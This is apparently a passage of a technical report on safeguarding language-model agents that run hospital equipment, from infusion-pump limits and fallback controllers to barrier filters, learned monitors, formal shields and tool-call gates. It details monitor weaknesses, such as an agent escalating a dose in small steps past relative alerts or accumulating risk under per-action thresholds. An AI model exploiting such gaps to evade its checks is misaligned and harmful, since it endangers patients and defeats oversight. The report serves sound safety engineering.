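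Serious harm is also uncommon, which makes a reduction hard to measure. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* covers 2,008 infusions observed in 16 English hospital trusts. Observers found errors in 11.5% of the infusions and judged the errors potentially harmful in only 1.1%. Many errors involve doses that are within range but wrong for the patient. According to the Joint Commission, the safety organization ECRI estimated in 2013 that dose-checking software could have prevented 28% of infusion errors, while linking pumps to medical records could have prevented 75% of the reported problems.

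The case for hard limits is therefore strong for gross overdoses, provided staff use the drug library. It is much weaker for two- to fivefold errors, which an agent with a mostly correct understanding of the patient might make.

### Orders sent automatically to the pump

When an infusion pump is linked to the electronic medical record, a physician enters an order in the record and a pharmacist verifies it. The nurse typically scans barcodes on the patient, the drug and the pump. The record then sends the drug, concentration, dose, rate and weight to the pump, and the nurse reviews them and starts the infusion. In two-way systems, the pump also reports the infusion back to the record. Mamdani and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of US hospitals had such links in 2021.

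The link removes the manual step in which someone could enter 7 instead of 0.1. It also keeps infusions in the library, because each one programmed automatically needs a matching entry there. With barcode scanning, the link can prevent some errors that no dose limit detects. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* lists the wrong patient, the wrong drug, the wrong time and an omitted dose among them.

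Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, found five studies of these links in hospitals. The studies reported fewer errors of certain kinds, more use of the library and fewer overrides of high-risk alerts. All five compared results before and after the change without a control group, so the reviewers rated their risk of bias as serious.

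A search found no incident data on errors the link adds, but some are easy to foresee. A wrong order now reaches the pump exactly as the physician entered it. If the nurse scans the wrong pump, a correct order for one drug may control the flow of another. Nurses also have less reason to read each number. In *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, a medicines manager at a US hospital describes the nurse's remaining task for heparin as clicking "I accept". When the network fails, staff have to program pumps by hand with less recent practice, so the Joint Commission advises hospitals to prepare procedures for outages.

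The link also matters for the command inventory, because an agent that can write orders in the medical record may be able to set a pump's rate even if it has no pump tool. If the pharmacist and the nurse both approve the agent's orders out of habit, nobody has checked the dose.

### Limits for an agent that programs a pump

Mamdani and colleagues knew of no AI algorithm built into a smart pump as of March 2026, so the rules for an agent have to come from experience with people. Most importantly, the agent should not be able to override a soft limit or switch the pump to basic mode. It should also be unable to change the care area, the patient's weight or the drug concentration, because each affects what the limits permit. For example, a false weight of 140 kg would double the 70 kg patient's dose without changing the number the software checks. The gateway should not offer commands in mL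 per hour, since that is how basic mode works.

When the agent requests a dose above a soft limit, the gateway should hold the request until a clinician confirms or refuses it. When the gateway refuses a dose above a hard limit, it should not clip the dose to the limit or invite the agent to try again with the highest permitted value. For example, clipping an entry of 7 to the Bogotá limit of 0.8 mcg/kg/min would deliver eight times the ordered dose. An entry that far out of range probably means the agent has confused the units, so a clinician should compare the request with the order.

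The gateway can also use the order to narrow the range:

max(L_library, L_order) ≤ dose ≤ min(H_library, H_order),

where L and H are the lower and upper limits. If the physician permits 0.05 to 0.3 mcg/kg/min, the gateway refuses the fivefold error of 0.5 that the library would accept. These limits have to come from an order that the physician signed, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

Step-change alerts need a fixed reference, for the same reason that limits on building setpoints do. If the alert triggers only when a dose is more than 50% above the previous one, an agent can raise the dose from 0.1 to 0.76 mcg/kg/min in five steps without triggering it. The gateway should compare each requested dose with the last dose a clinician approved.

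The agent should rarely need a clinician's confirmation. If it adjusted ten pumps every hour, or 240 times a day, and triggered overridable alerts as often as the staff in the study by Souza and colleagues (31 per 100 infusions), clinicians would face about 74 confirmations a day and would probably start approving them without reading them. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the agent's ordinary range well inside the soft limits. It can also record how often clinicians refuse the agent's requests. If they almost never do, someone should review a sample of the approvals to find out whether the limits are too tight or the clinicians have stopped reading the requests.

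## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A fixed dose limit treats a 2.8-unit bolus the same way however much insulin is still active in the body. A runtime monitor also uses current measurements, so it can allow the agent a wide range of commands while the system is far from harm and tighten the limits as it gets closer. Its protection depends on the accuracy of those measurements and of the prediction of what each command will do. The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it refuses a command.

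### The Simplex architecture

Many runtime monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller simple enough to verify, and a rule for switching between them. In the hospital, the agent would be the untrusted controller, and a short program of fixed rules would be the trusted fallback controller. Engineers would then have to verify the fallback and the switching rule, but not the language model.

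The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while recovery is still possible. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can prevent harm. The monitor accepts a command only if every state that could result before the next check is also in R. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system is still in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R.

Suppose the hospital's server room must stay at or below 27 °C, and its temperature changes every five minutes according to

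T_next = T + 1 − 2u,

where u is the cooling, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Suppose also that the fallback is a separate cooling unit that takes two steps to start. With the main cooling off, the room warms by 2 °C in that time, so R ends at 25 °C. If the room is at 24.5 °C and the agent proposes u = 0.1, the next temperature would be 25.3 °C. The monitor has to switch now, although the room is 2.5 °C below its limit. If it waited until 27 °C, the fallback would work exactly as designed and the room could still reach 29 °C.

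On BACnet equipment, the fallback should write at a priority between the agent's and the manual operator's, such as level 9 if the agent uses level 10. The monitor should also clear the agent's slot, so the old command does not return when the fallback relinquishes control.

The monitor should require a larger margin to return control to the agent than to let the agent keep it. Otherwise, the agent and the fallback controller could alternate every few minutes near the edge of R and wear out the compressors. For the server room, the monitor might wait until the temperature has stayed below 24 °C for half an hour before returning control.

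### Barrier conditions

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the agent. A barrier condition can instead correct a single command and leave the agent in charge. The engineer defines a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state. Each command must then satisfy

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most the fraction γ in each step. Du and Chan give the equivalent condition for continuous time and describe a filter that changes a command as little as possible to satisfy it.

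For the server room, let h = 27 − T and γ = 0.5, and assume the main cooling now responds within one step. At 26 °C the margin is 1 °C, so at least 0.5 °C must remain after the next step. The next temperature, 27 − 2u, must be at most 26.5 °C, so u must be at least 0.25. If the agent proposes 0.1, the filter raises it to 0.25.

If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 °C in either direction, the room may really be at 26.3 °C. The margin is then 0.7 °C, of which 0.35 °C must remain. The next temperature, 27.3 − 2u, must be at most 26.65 °C, and the minimum cooling rises to 0.325. In general, the filter requires

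u ≥ (1 − γh) / 2,

with h calculated from the warmest temperature that the reading allows. With an accurate sensor, the agent is free to choose any cooling at 25 °C or below. At 27 °C it must use at least 0.5, which holds the temperature steady.

A smaller γ makes the filter act earlier. At 26 °C, γ = 0.1 would require cooling of 0.45, while γ = 1 would require none and let the room reach its limit in one step.

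If every command satisfies the condition, the margin after n steps is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times the starting margin, so it never becomes negative. This guarantee assumes the equation describes the room correctly. If new servers add 1.5 °C per step instead of 1, cooling of 0.25 takes the room from 26 to 27 °C. The filter then requires cooling of 0.5, and the next step ends at 27.5 °C. To prevent this, the engineer has to design for the largest plausible heat load, which raises the minimum cooling at 26 °C to 0.5.

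The guarantee also assumes that the equipment can carry out the required command. If a fault limits cooling to 0.4, the room warms by 0.2 °C per step even at maximum cooling, and eventually no available command satisfies the condition. The monitor then needs another remedy, such as shutting down some of the servers.

Choosing h is harder when commands act slowly. For the insulin pump, h = G − 70 looks reasonable, where G is glucose in mg/dL. But at 250 mg/dL this function would let almost any bolus through, since little of the insulin acts within the next five minutes. A better function counts the insulin that has yet to act:

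h = G − ISF × IOB − 70.

For the earlier patient, with an ISF of 50 and 2.5 units on board, h is 250 − 125 − 70 = 55. Each further unit lowers h by 50, so the largest bolus that keeps h nonnegative is 1.1 units. The filter would stop the agent's request for 2.8 units.

### Predictive safety filters

This formula ignores meals, exercise and the time that insulin takes to act. A predictive safety filter handles such effects by simulating the future. As Du and Chan describe it, the filter accepts a proposed command or corrects it, using a certified backup controller as its reference. A typical design works as follows:

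1. The filter predicts the state that the agent's command would produce.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed time ahead.
3. It accepts the command if the whole predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the backup can keep safe.
4. Otherwise, it looks for the closest command that passes the same test. If there is none, it continues with the backup plan from the last command that passed.

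The last step ensures the filter always has a plan, because it never accepts a command without one. As with a barrier condition, the plan is safe only if the model and measurements are accurate enough.

For the insulin pump, the simulation has to cover the several hours during which insulin acts. The backup controller could suspend delivery while the model predicts low glucose and then return to the patient's preset basal rate. It cannot suspend delivery indefinitely, because that would risk ketoacidosis.

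The filter should also check doses against a range of insulin sensitivities, since sensitivity varies between people and over the day. If one unit might lower this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50, no more than 3 units can be active without the predicted level falling below 70 mg/dL. With 2.5 units already active, the largest permitted bolus falls from 1.1 to 0.5 units. If the range is too wide, the filter will refuse insulin that the patient needs.

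### Learned monitors for text-based agents

Engineers may have no equation to predict what happens next when an agent works from text descriptions. Researchers have trained monitors for such agents on the outcomes of earlier runs.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to serve as both monitor and fallback. In their main test, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using only text about the car's position and surroundings. The researchers trained the monitor by reinforcement learning, scoring it by how close the car came to an obstacle or the edge of the road. The monitor learned to estimate whether the car could still avoid a crash after a given action, and to choose a safer action if not.

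When this model drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison controller that received the car's exact position failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, an older general-purpose model prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4%.

The experiment also shows that a monitor helps little if it acts too late. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a fallback that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start. The pair barely improved on the unprotected agents, because the fallback usually took over when a crash was no longer avoidable. A version that simply stopped the simulation had the lowest failure rate, but its agents completed no more trips than before, and a real car at speed cannot stop instantly.

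Even the better monitor overestimated what its own fallback could recover from (R, in Simplex terms). It flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not save the car.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the risk from recorded runs. Its monitor reduces each situation to a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation leads to another. In the paper's stove example, the robot went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or about 17%. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It gives possible transitions that never appear in the records a small probability instead of zero.

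In simulated driving, this monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried two responses to a warning in household tasks. Prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behavior by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent finished fewer tasks. The check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tasks and about 100 in driving.

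Only halting the agent is a bound as the term is used here, because the model still chooses what to do after a new prompt. The estimated frequencies also apply only to the agent that produced the records. If the supplier replaced the model, the hospital would have to collect new runs and re-estimate the frequencies.

Neither monitor is reliable enough to be the only protection on an insulin pump. A learned monitor layered above a barrier condition could still give early warning, for example by detecting that an agent has started to repeat the same correction.

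### Slow models, timeouts and stale readings

The calculations so far assume that each command uses a current reading and takes effect at once. But a language model may take seconds or minutes to reply, and some calls fail.

Du and Chan describe the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified control loop. They match the model's faults to known problems in control over unreliable networks. They treat its reply time as a delay, a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance, and a timeout as a lost message, after which the fast loop keeps the last setting.

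Du and Chan derive a general claim about stability from this picture. If the fast loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the combined system should stay within some distance of its ideal behavior, and that distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between decisions. They call this a design template and say explicitly that it is not a theorem. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the framework guarantees stability, but that is true only of a system for which someone has proved the necessary conditions. They identify the lack of such proofs as the field's central open problem.

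The bound on the model's errors is the hardest condition to meet. Du and Chan write it as

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε),

where δ is the error in the model's setting and β(ε) limits the probability of an error larger than ε. This still allows very large errors with some small probability. For a numerical setpoint, an envelope can supply a firmer bound. If the supply-air setpoint must lie between 12 and 16 °C, the error cannot exceed 4 °C, whatever the model does. An engineer can then test whether the local controller and the building tolerate every value in that range. Such a test does not cover the instability that switching between controllers can cause, which Du and Chan find that researchers have largely left unanalyzed.

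The mathematics of barrier conditions is well established. It applies to the fast loop no matter who chose the settings, as long as the filter checks every command before it reaches the equipment.

The filter has to keep checking between the agent's decisions. Suppose it permits cooling of 0.25 in the server room at 26 °C and the model then times out. If the cooling stays at 0.25, the room warms by 0.5 °C every five minutes, passing 27 °C after 10 minutes and reaching 32 °C after an hour. A filter that ran only when a new command arrived would not prevent this. The fast loop should recalculate the minimum cooling at every step, which would raise it to 0.375 at 26.5 °C.

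Old readings also reduce the margin. Without cooling, this room can warm by 0.2 °C a minute, so a two-minute-old reading could be 0.4 °C too low. Adding the sensor error of 0.3 °C, the room could be at 26.7 °C when the reading is 26 °C, and the minimum cooling rises from 0.325 to 0.425. The monitor should use its own latest reading, not the one the agent used. Each command should also include the time of the readings it was based on, so that the gateway can reject a decision that took too long.

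A reading with a recent timestamp may still be stale, because a failed sensor, or the software that relays its data, may repeat an old value with a new time attached. For glucose, a monitor can check whether the value has stayed exactly constant for longer than is plausible, or has jumped faster than glucose can change in the body. In either case, the monitor should treat the reading as missing.

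### Choosing the safe state

Many software safeguards respond to trouble by stopping the agent or cutting off its access. When the agent controls physical equipment, whether the equipment should also stop is a separate decision, and the right choice depends on what the equipment was doing.

| Equipment | What could happen if it stops | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Ketoacidosis after several hours | Suspend if glucose is heading too low, otherwise use the preset basal rate |
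| Noradrenaline pump | Dangerous fall in blood pressure within minutes | Last rate that a clinician approved, with an urgent call to a nurse |
| Isolation room | Infectious air enters the corridor | Exhaust fan at a fixed speed, with less air supplied than removed |
| Operating room in use | Unfiltered air reaches the wound | Supply fan at a fixed speed, with more air supplied than removed |
| Server room | Servers overheat | Full cooling |

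Pausing insulin for an hour or so is usually safe, and it is the right response when glucose is low and falling. But the effect of noradrenaline fades within minutes. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, note that guidelines for shock generally recommend a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and that persistent low pressure is associated with higher mortality. A monitor that stopped a noradrenaline pump whenever the agent behaved oddly could cause the low blood pressure it was meant to prevent.

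Holding the last approved rate is safer, but only for a while, because the patient may deteriorate and need more or recover and need less. A nurse who takes over may not restore the right pressure quickly. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive-care nurses with detailed instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goals for a noradrenaline infusion.

A Simplex system needs a fallback that has been shown to work, and the evidence does not yet support using a simple automatic controller for this drug. Sriram and colleagues tested such a controller on anesthetized pigs. With noradrenaline, it raised blood pressure by more than 15 mmHg in about two minutes on average, but kept it within 5 mmHg of the target only 57% of the time. Surgery on the same animals disturbed the results.

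A single fallback program for all ventilation would endanger either isolation rooms or operating rooms, because an isolation room for a patient with an airborne infection must draw air in from the corridor and an operating room must push air out. Suppose an isolation room's supply fan delivers 400 m³ an hour and its exhaust fan removes 500, so 100 flow in around the door. If a monitor shuts off both fans, the inward flow stops and infectious air can drift out. If it shuts off only the exhaust fan, the supply fan pushes up to 400 m³ an hour into the corridor.

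### Fallback and handover in medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007) states that the standard covers many types of controller, including neural networks, but excludes those that take no measurement from a patient. It would therefore apply to an agent that doses insulin from sensor readings but not to one that controls an air handler. The standard defines a fallback mode as the state the system enters when its controller stops after detecting a fault.

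The standard defines the part of the controller that calculates the output as having a deterministic relationship to the measured signal. This definition fits language models poorly, because a model that samples its answers may respond differently to identical readings. The agent could instead propose only a glucose target, leaving the pump's own dosing algorithm as the closed-loop controller.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of an amendment, requires a device to be able to log its target, its controller's output, the controlled measurement and any other patient measurement the controller uses. It also requires manufacturers to consider the uncertainty in their model of how the patient responds to treatment.

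FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends following the standard's clause on fallback modes. The guidance is not binding. It gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, which manufacturers should discuss with the agency, but its general advice on faults and handover would apply to a device that includes a language model.

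FDA asks manufacturers to consider sensor accuracy, delay, drift, and interference, and how the controller responds to poor or missing data. Some devices may need to detect sensor faults themselves and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that FDA added sensor failure and calibration drift to its list after comments from Medtronic and GE. The guidance also warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough to control treatment. With an insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) of 50 mg/dL per unit, a glucose reading that is 50 mg/dL too high adds one unit to a correction dose.

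In FDA's example of a sensor fault, a drug-delivery device whose sensor has become disconnected notifies the user and can continue delivery at a predetermined level, without sensor feedback. The device should show how much drug it has delivered, the history of the patient's vital signs, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem. The fallback must not hinder a user who wants to take over. FDA also asks designers to allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. On a ward where a nurse may take ten minutes to arrive, the fallback therefore needs to be safe for at least that long.

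Before automatic treatment resumes after a fallback, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Suppose a patient injects 2 units with an insulin pen while the pump is in fallback. If nobody enters them, the calculated insulin on board will be too low, and the next correction dose could be 2 units too large.

Automatic control can also hide the need for a handover. If a controller keeps a patient's blood pressure at 65 mmHg by steadily raising the noradrenaline rate, the pressure alarm won't sound even as the patient gets worse. FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past delivery and warn the user when it nears its safe limits or has delivered the maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

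Two control loops that are safe on their own may also interfere with each other. FDA gives the example of one loop that controls the depth of anesthesia and another that controls blood pressure. Anesthetics can lower blood pressure, so the second loop may respond by giving more noradrenaline. If an agent supervises both loops, a monitor that checks each drug separately could miss that both doses are rising steadily together.

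A warning also works only if the person acts on it. Pandya and colleagues tested their monitor as an adviser to a driver simulated by another language model, and gave the monitor the correct action to recommend. Its advice reduced failures from 55% to 25%. When the driver responded only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 68% to 57%. Simulated drivers are a poor guide to how nurses behave, but FDA is similarly concerned that people who supervise automation may check it less often, lose track of the patient's condition, and gradually lose the skill to take over.

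## Formal shields from safe reinforcement learning

A barrier condition protects equipment only if an engineer can define a good measure of the safety margin. This is difficult for machines that switch on and off and have minimum running times, because a command that looks harmless can leave no safe command at the next step. With a shield, the engineer instead writes a safety rule and a model of the equipment, and an algorithm computes which commands are safe in each state.

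### From circuits to learning programs

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them as a way to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that are too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may respond to waiting cars, neighboring lights and the weather, but the shield needs only three rules: the two roads never have green at once, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when that output would break a rule. Engineers can build the shield without knowing the controller's design, so they only have to certify the shield.

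In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more total reward. On real equipment, it would discover that an action is harmful by trying it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore placed a shield between the learning program and its environment. In their simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

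The method doesn't depend on how the program learned or whether it is still learning, so it can also guard a language-model agent if someone can model the equipment.

### A chiller worked by hand

The algorithm treats safety as a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks the outcome from those that the model allows. The algorithm starts with all the states that the rule allows and deletes any state in which no action is certain to stay inside the set. A deletion can leave another state without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. In symbols, if W₀ is the set of allowed states,

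W_{i+1} = { s in W_i : for some action a, Post(s, a) ⊆ W_i },

where Post(s, a) is the set of states that could follow action a in state s. The final set W contains exactly the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever. The shield permits action a in state s only if all of Post(s, a) lies in W. If the model is correct, the permitted actions are A_safe(s), the safe subset of commands defined at the start.

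Suppose one of the hospital's chillers cools a water tank. Temperature levels 0 to 3 are allowed, and level 4 is too warm. Running the chiller lowers the level by 1 per step, down to 0. While the chiller is off, the level stays the same or rises by 1 per step. To protect the compressor, each "off" command keeps the chiller off for two steps. A state therefore consists of a level and a lock, which is "free" when the agent may choose and "locked off" when the chiller must stay off for one more step. This gives eight allowed states.

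| Level | Free, "run" leads to | Free, "off" leads to | Locked off leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 free | 0 or 1 locked | 0 or 1 free |
| 1 | 0 free | 1 or 2 locked | 1 or 2 free |
| 2 | 1 free | 2 or 3 locked | 2 or 3 free |
| 3 | 2 free | 3 or **4** locked | 3 or **4** free |

A check that looks one step ahead would allow "off" at level 2, because the level can reach only 3 in that step. But the chiller is then locked off at level 3, so the water may reach level 4 on the next step and no command can prevent it.

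In its first pass, the algorithm deletes the state "level 3, locked off", whose only action may lead to level 4. It keeps "level 3, free", because running the chiller leads to level 2. In the second pass, every remaining state has a safe action, so the algorithm stops with seven states. The shield forbids "off" at level 2, since that could lead to the deleted state. The agent may choose freely at levels 0 and 1 and has to run the chiller at levels 2 and 3.

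The algorithm needs more passes for a longer lock. If "off" lasted three steps, it would first delete the locked states at level 3, then the state at level 2 with two locked steps remaining. The shield would then permit "off" only at level 0.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar example, a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 liters. Its inlet valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and an open valve can add 2 liters a second. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and bring a tank at 93 liters to 99. It also opens the valve when the tank is nearly empty. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and computing it took less than a second.

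Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. It may still block many actions that would have turned out well, because the model allows outcomes that rarely happen.

### Offering safe commands or correcting unsafe ones

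A shield can act before the agent chooses, by offering only safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice.

The gateway could offer safe actions to a language-model agent by listing the currently permitted commands in the tool's description. This prevents many refusals and retries. However, the agent may take a minute to answer, and by then the water may have warmed from level 1 to level 2. The gateway therefore has to check the command again when it arrives, and the guarantee comes from this second check.

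To correct an unsafe command, the gateway must replace it with a safe one. The basic method of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes any fixed safe action. Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the engineer choose the replacement, such as braking for a vehicle or the action with the lowest risk. The choice is better informed if the agent submits several commands in order of preference and the shield carries out the first safe one. In one of the maze tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, the only learner that found the best path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

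The gateway can correct the agent's commands to the chiller, because running the chiller instead of resting it wastes some electricity. For drug doses, the gateway should refuse the request, as it does when a request exceeds a hard limit. In either case, it must tell the agent what it did, as it does when it clips a setpoint.

### Probabilistic shields

Suppose the chiller can trip while running, so the water may warm even after a "run" command. The algorithm deletes both states at level 3, then both at level 2, and so on until none are left. No shield exists for this model, even if the chiller trips only once in ten years.

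Probabilistic shields allow actions with a small risk. They need a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability that the system eventually breaks the rule if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield permits every action whose risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one.

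Assume again that the chiller is reliable when running, and that the level rises in 10% of the steps when the chiller is off. Switching off at level 2 breaks the rule only if the level rises twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A shield with a threshold of 2% permits this. But if the agent does it 24 times a day, the daily chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, even though each decision is under the threshold.

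Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields which judge each action separately in this way do not guarantee an overall limit on risk. They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce such a limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose half of all days are hot and the other half humid, and on either kind of day the agent could send a command that would certainly break the rule. The hospital tolerates a violation on 50% of days. An agent that sends the command only on hot days, or only on humid days, is within the limit, but one that sends it on both breaks the rule every day. On a hot day, the shield has no information about what the agent would do on a humid one. If it permits the command on both kinds of day, the agent may break the rule every day. If it blocks the command on either, it may interfere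 with an acceptable agent.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from a log of the agent's choices. Their algorithm adds one choice at a time to the permitted set, and only if the worst policy that the set would then allow stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that reached a bad state in 24% of runs without a shield, with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Runs reaching a bad state | Agent's choices permitted |
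|---|---|---|
| Classic, no risk accepted | 0% | 21% |
| Separate threshold for each action | 24% | 100% |
| Built from logged choices | 20% | 66% |

In the drone tests, a classic shield can restrict the agent much more than a shield built from logs, but the difference varied widely. It was small for agents that chose at random. In one test with a cautious agent and the same limit, the classic shield permitted 2% of the choices, while the shield built from logs permitted nearly all of them.

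*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk budget instead. The agent starts with the total probability of violation that the engineer accepts, and each risky action uses some of it. With a budget of 5%, the agent could switch off the chiller at level 2 five times, and then the shield would permit only risk-free commands. The agent also specifies how to divide the remaining budget among the possible outcomes. In the weather example, it would have to assign its risk to hot days or humid days in advance, which would give the shield the information it lacked. Equipment that runs for years would need a new budget every day or month, and the guarantee would apply to each period separately.

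These calculations need probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from records. Suppose the hospital recorded 50 steps with the chiller off, and the level rose in five of them. The best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. At 22%, the risk of switching off at level 2 is nearly 5%, above the 2% threshold. With 500 rises in 5,000 steps, the upper end of the interval is about 11% and the risk about 1.2%, so the shield could permit the command.

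Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared both approaches in simulated games and a media-streaming task. Shields that used the best estimate often missed the required level of safety with a small or moderate number of samples. Shields that used the whole interval, built for 95% confidence, met that level in every test, but with few samples the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. The researchers took as many as 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, which is easy in a simulator, but a hospital cannot collect that many for a chiller at its warmest permitted level.

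### Rules and simulated checks on tool calls

Several systems now apply the same idea to the tool calls of language-model agents. The simplest use rules that people write by hand. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user if the recipient is not a family member. For the insulin pump, a bolus request could trigger a rule that refuses the request if the glucose reading is more than ten minutes old. AgentSpec can stop an action, ask a person, carry out a set action or ask the model to reconsider, though the last option comes with no guarantee.

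Using hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in ten categories by simulated household robots. It also kept simulated cars from breaking traffic laws in every tested scenario. The checks took milliseconds.

AgentSpec enforces the rules it is given without computing the consequences of an action. A rule that forbids "off" at level 3 would still let the chiller enter the trap from level 2, unless the rule's author had worked out the trap beforehand. AgentSpec also used o1, an older OpenAI model, to write rules for the household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged, 96% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to find the missing rules, which produce no alerts.

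A simulator can replace many of the rules. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repair a simulated power grid in which some lines were already overloaded. Their gate runs each command on a copy of the simulator and inspects the result before the command takes effect. The check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds, far less time than the model needs to produce the command.

The difficult part was deciding what to accept. These grids needed several commands to recover, so the state after the first good command was still unsafe. The researchers compared four criteria on 24 such situations, with five runs of each:

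| The gate accepts a command if | Full recoveries |
|---|---|
| no overload remains afterward | 0 of 120 |
| the total overload does not grow by more than 5% | 96 of 120 |
| no new line becomes overloaded | 113 of 120 |
| no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows noticeably | 120 of 120 |

The gate that looked strictest blocked every first step and left the grid overloaded. The gate that used total overload could accept a command that relieved one line while worsening another. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, a command that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 units lowers the total but nearly doubles the overload on one line.

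A hospital would face the same problem after a chiller failure that leaves several wards too warm and an operating room too humid. If the gateway accepts only commands that bring every room back within limits at once, the agent cannot fix any of them. If it checks only the average across rooms, the agent may cool the wards while making the operating room worse. The gateway should instead compare each room with its own earlier condition.

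Zhou and colleagues prove that their gate never allows a new overload, even if an attacker controls the model's prompt and everything else the model reads, because the gate relies only on its own simulation. In 60 attacked runs with the gate, no attack made the grid worse or produced a false report of recovery. The proof is weaker for existing overloads. Each accepted command may increase an overload by 5%, so 14 commands could almost double it. The gate also simulates only one command ahead, so on the chiller it would simulate "off" at level 2, predict level 3 and accept the command.

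### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a program can enforce if it has to decide on each tool call before the call takes effect. If the program must also not interfere with agents that follow the rules, it can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens", where a finite record is enough to show a violation. The program also needs enough memory to recognize the violation. A cap on the day's total insulin meets these conditions. The program can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide on the payment before anyone can know whether the confirmation will come.

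A gate on the pump can refuse a second bolus until the agent has read the glucose sensor, but it cannot make an idle agent read the sensor or request a bolus that the patient needs. A shield that acts at every step, like the one for the water tank, can take a necessary action itself. A gate that acts only when the agent makes a call needs a timer and a fallback controller to do the same.

Ray's basic theorem treats a blocked call as having no effect on the outside world, which is fair for an unsent e-mail but not for a command to physical equipment. When a gateway refuses such a command, the previous one stays in force, as with rejected setpoints, and the physical state keeps changing. The model behind a shield therefore has to include "no new command" as an action with its own consequences.

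Ray also proves that if a rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Languages whose counters only go up avoid this problem under some further restrictions, and they can still express dose caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions. A hospital that wants to check its rules automatically should use a language restricted in this way.

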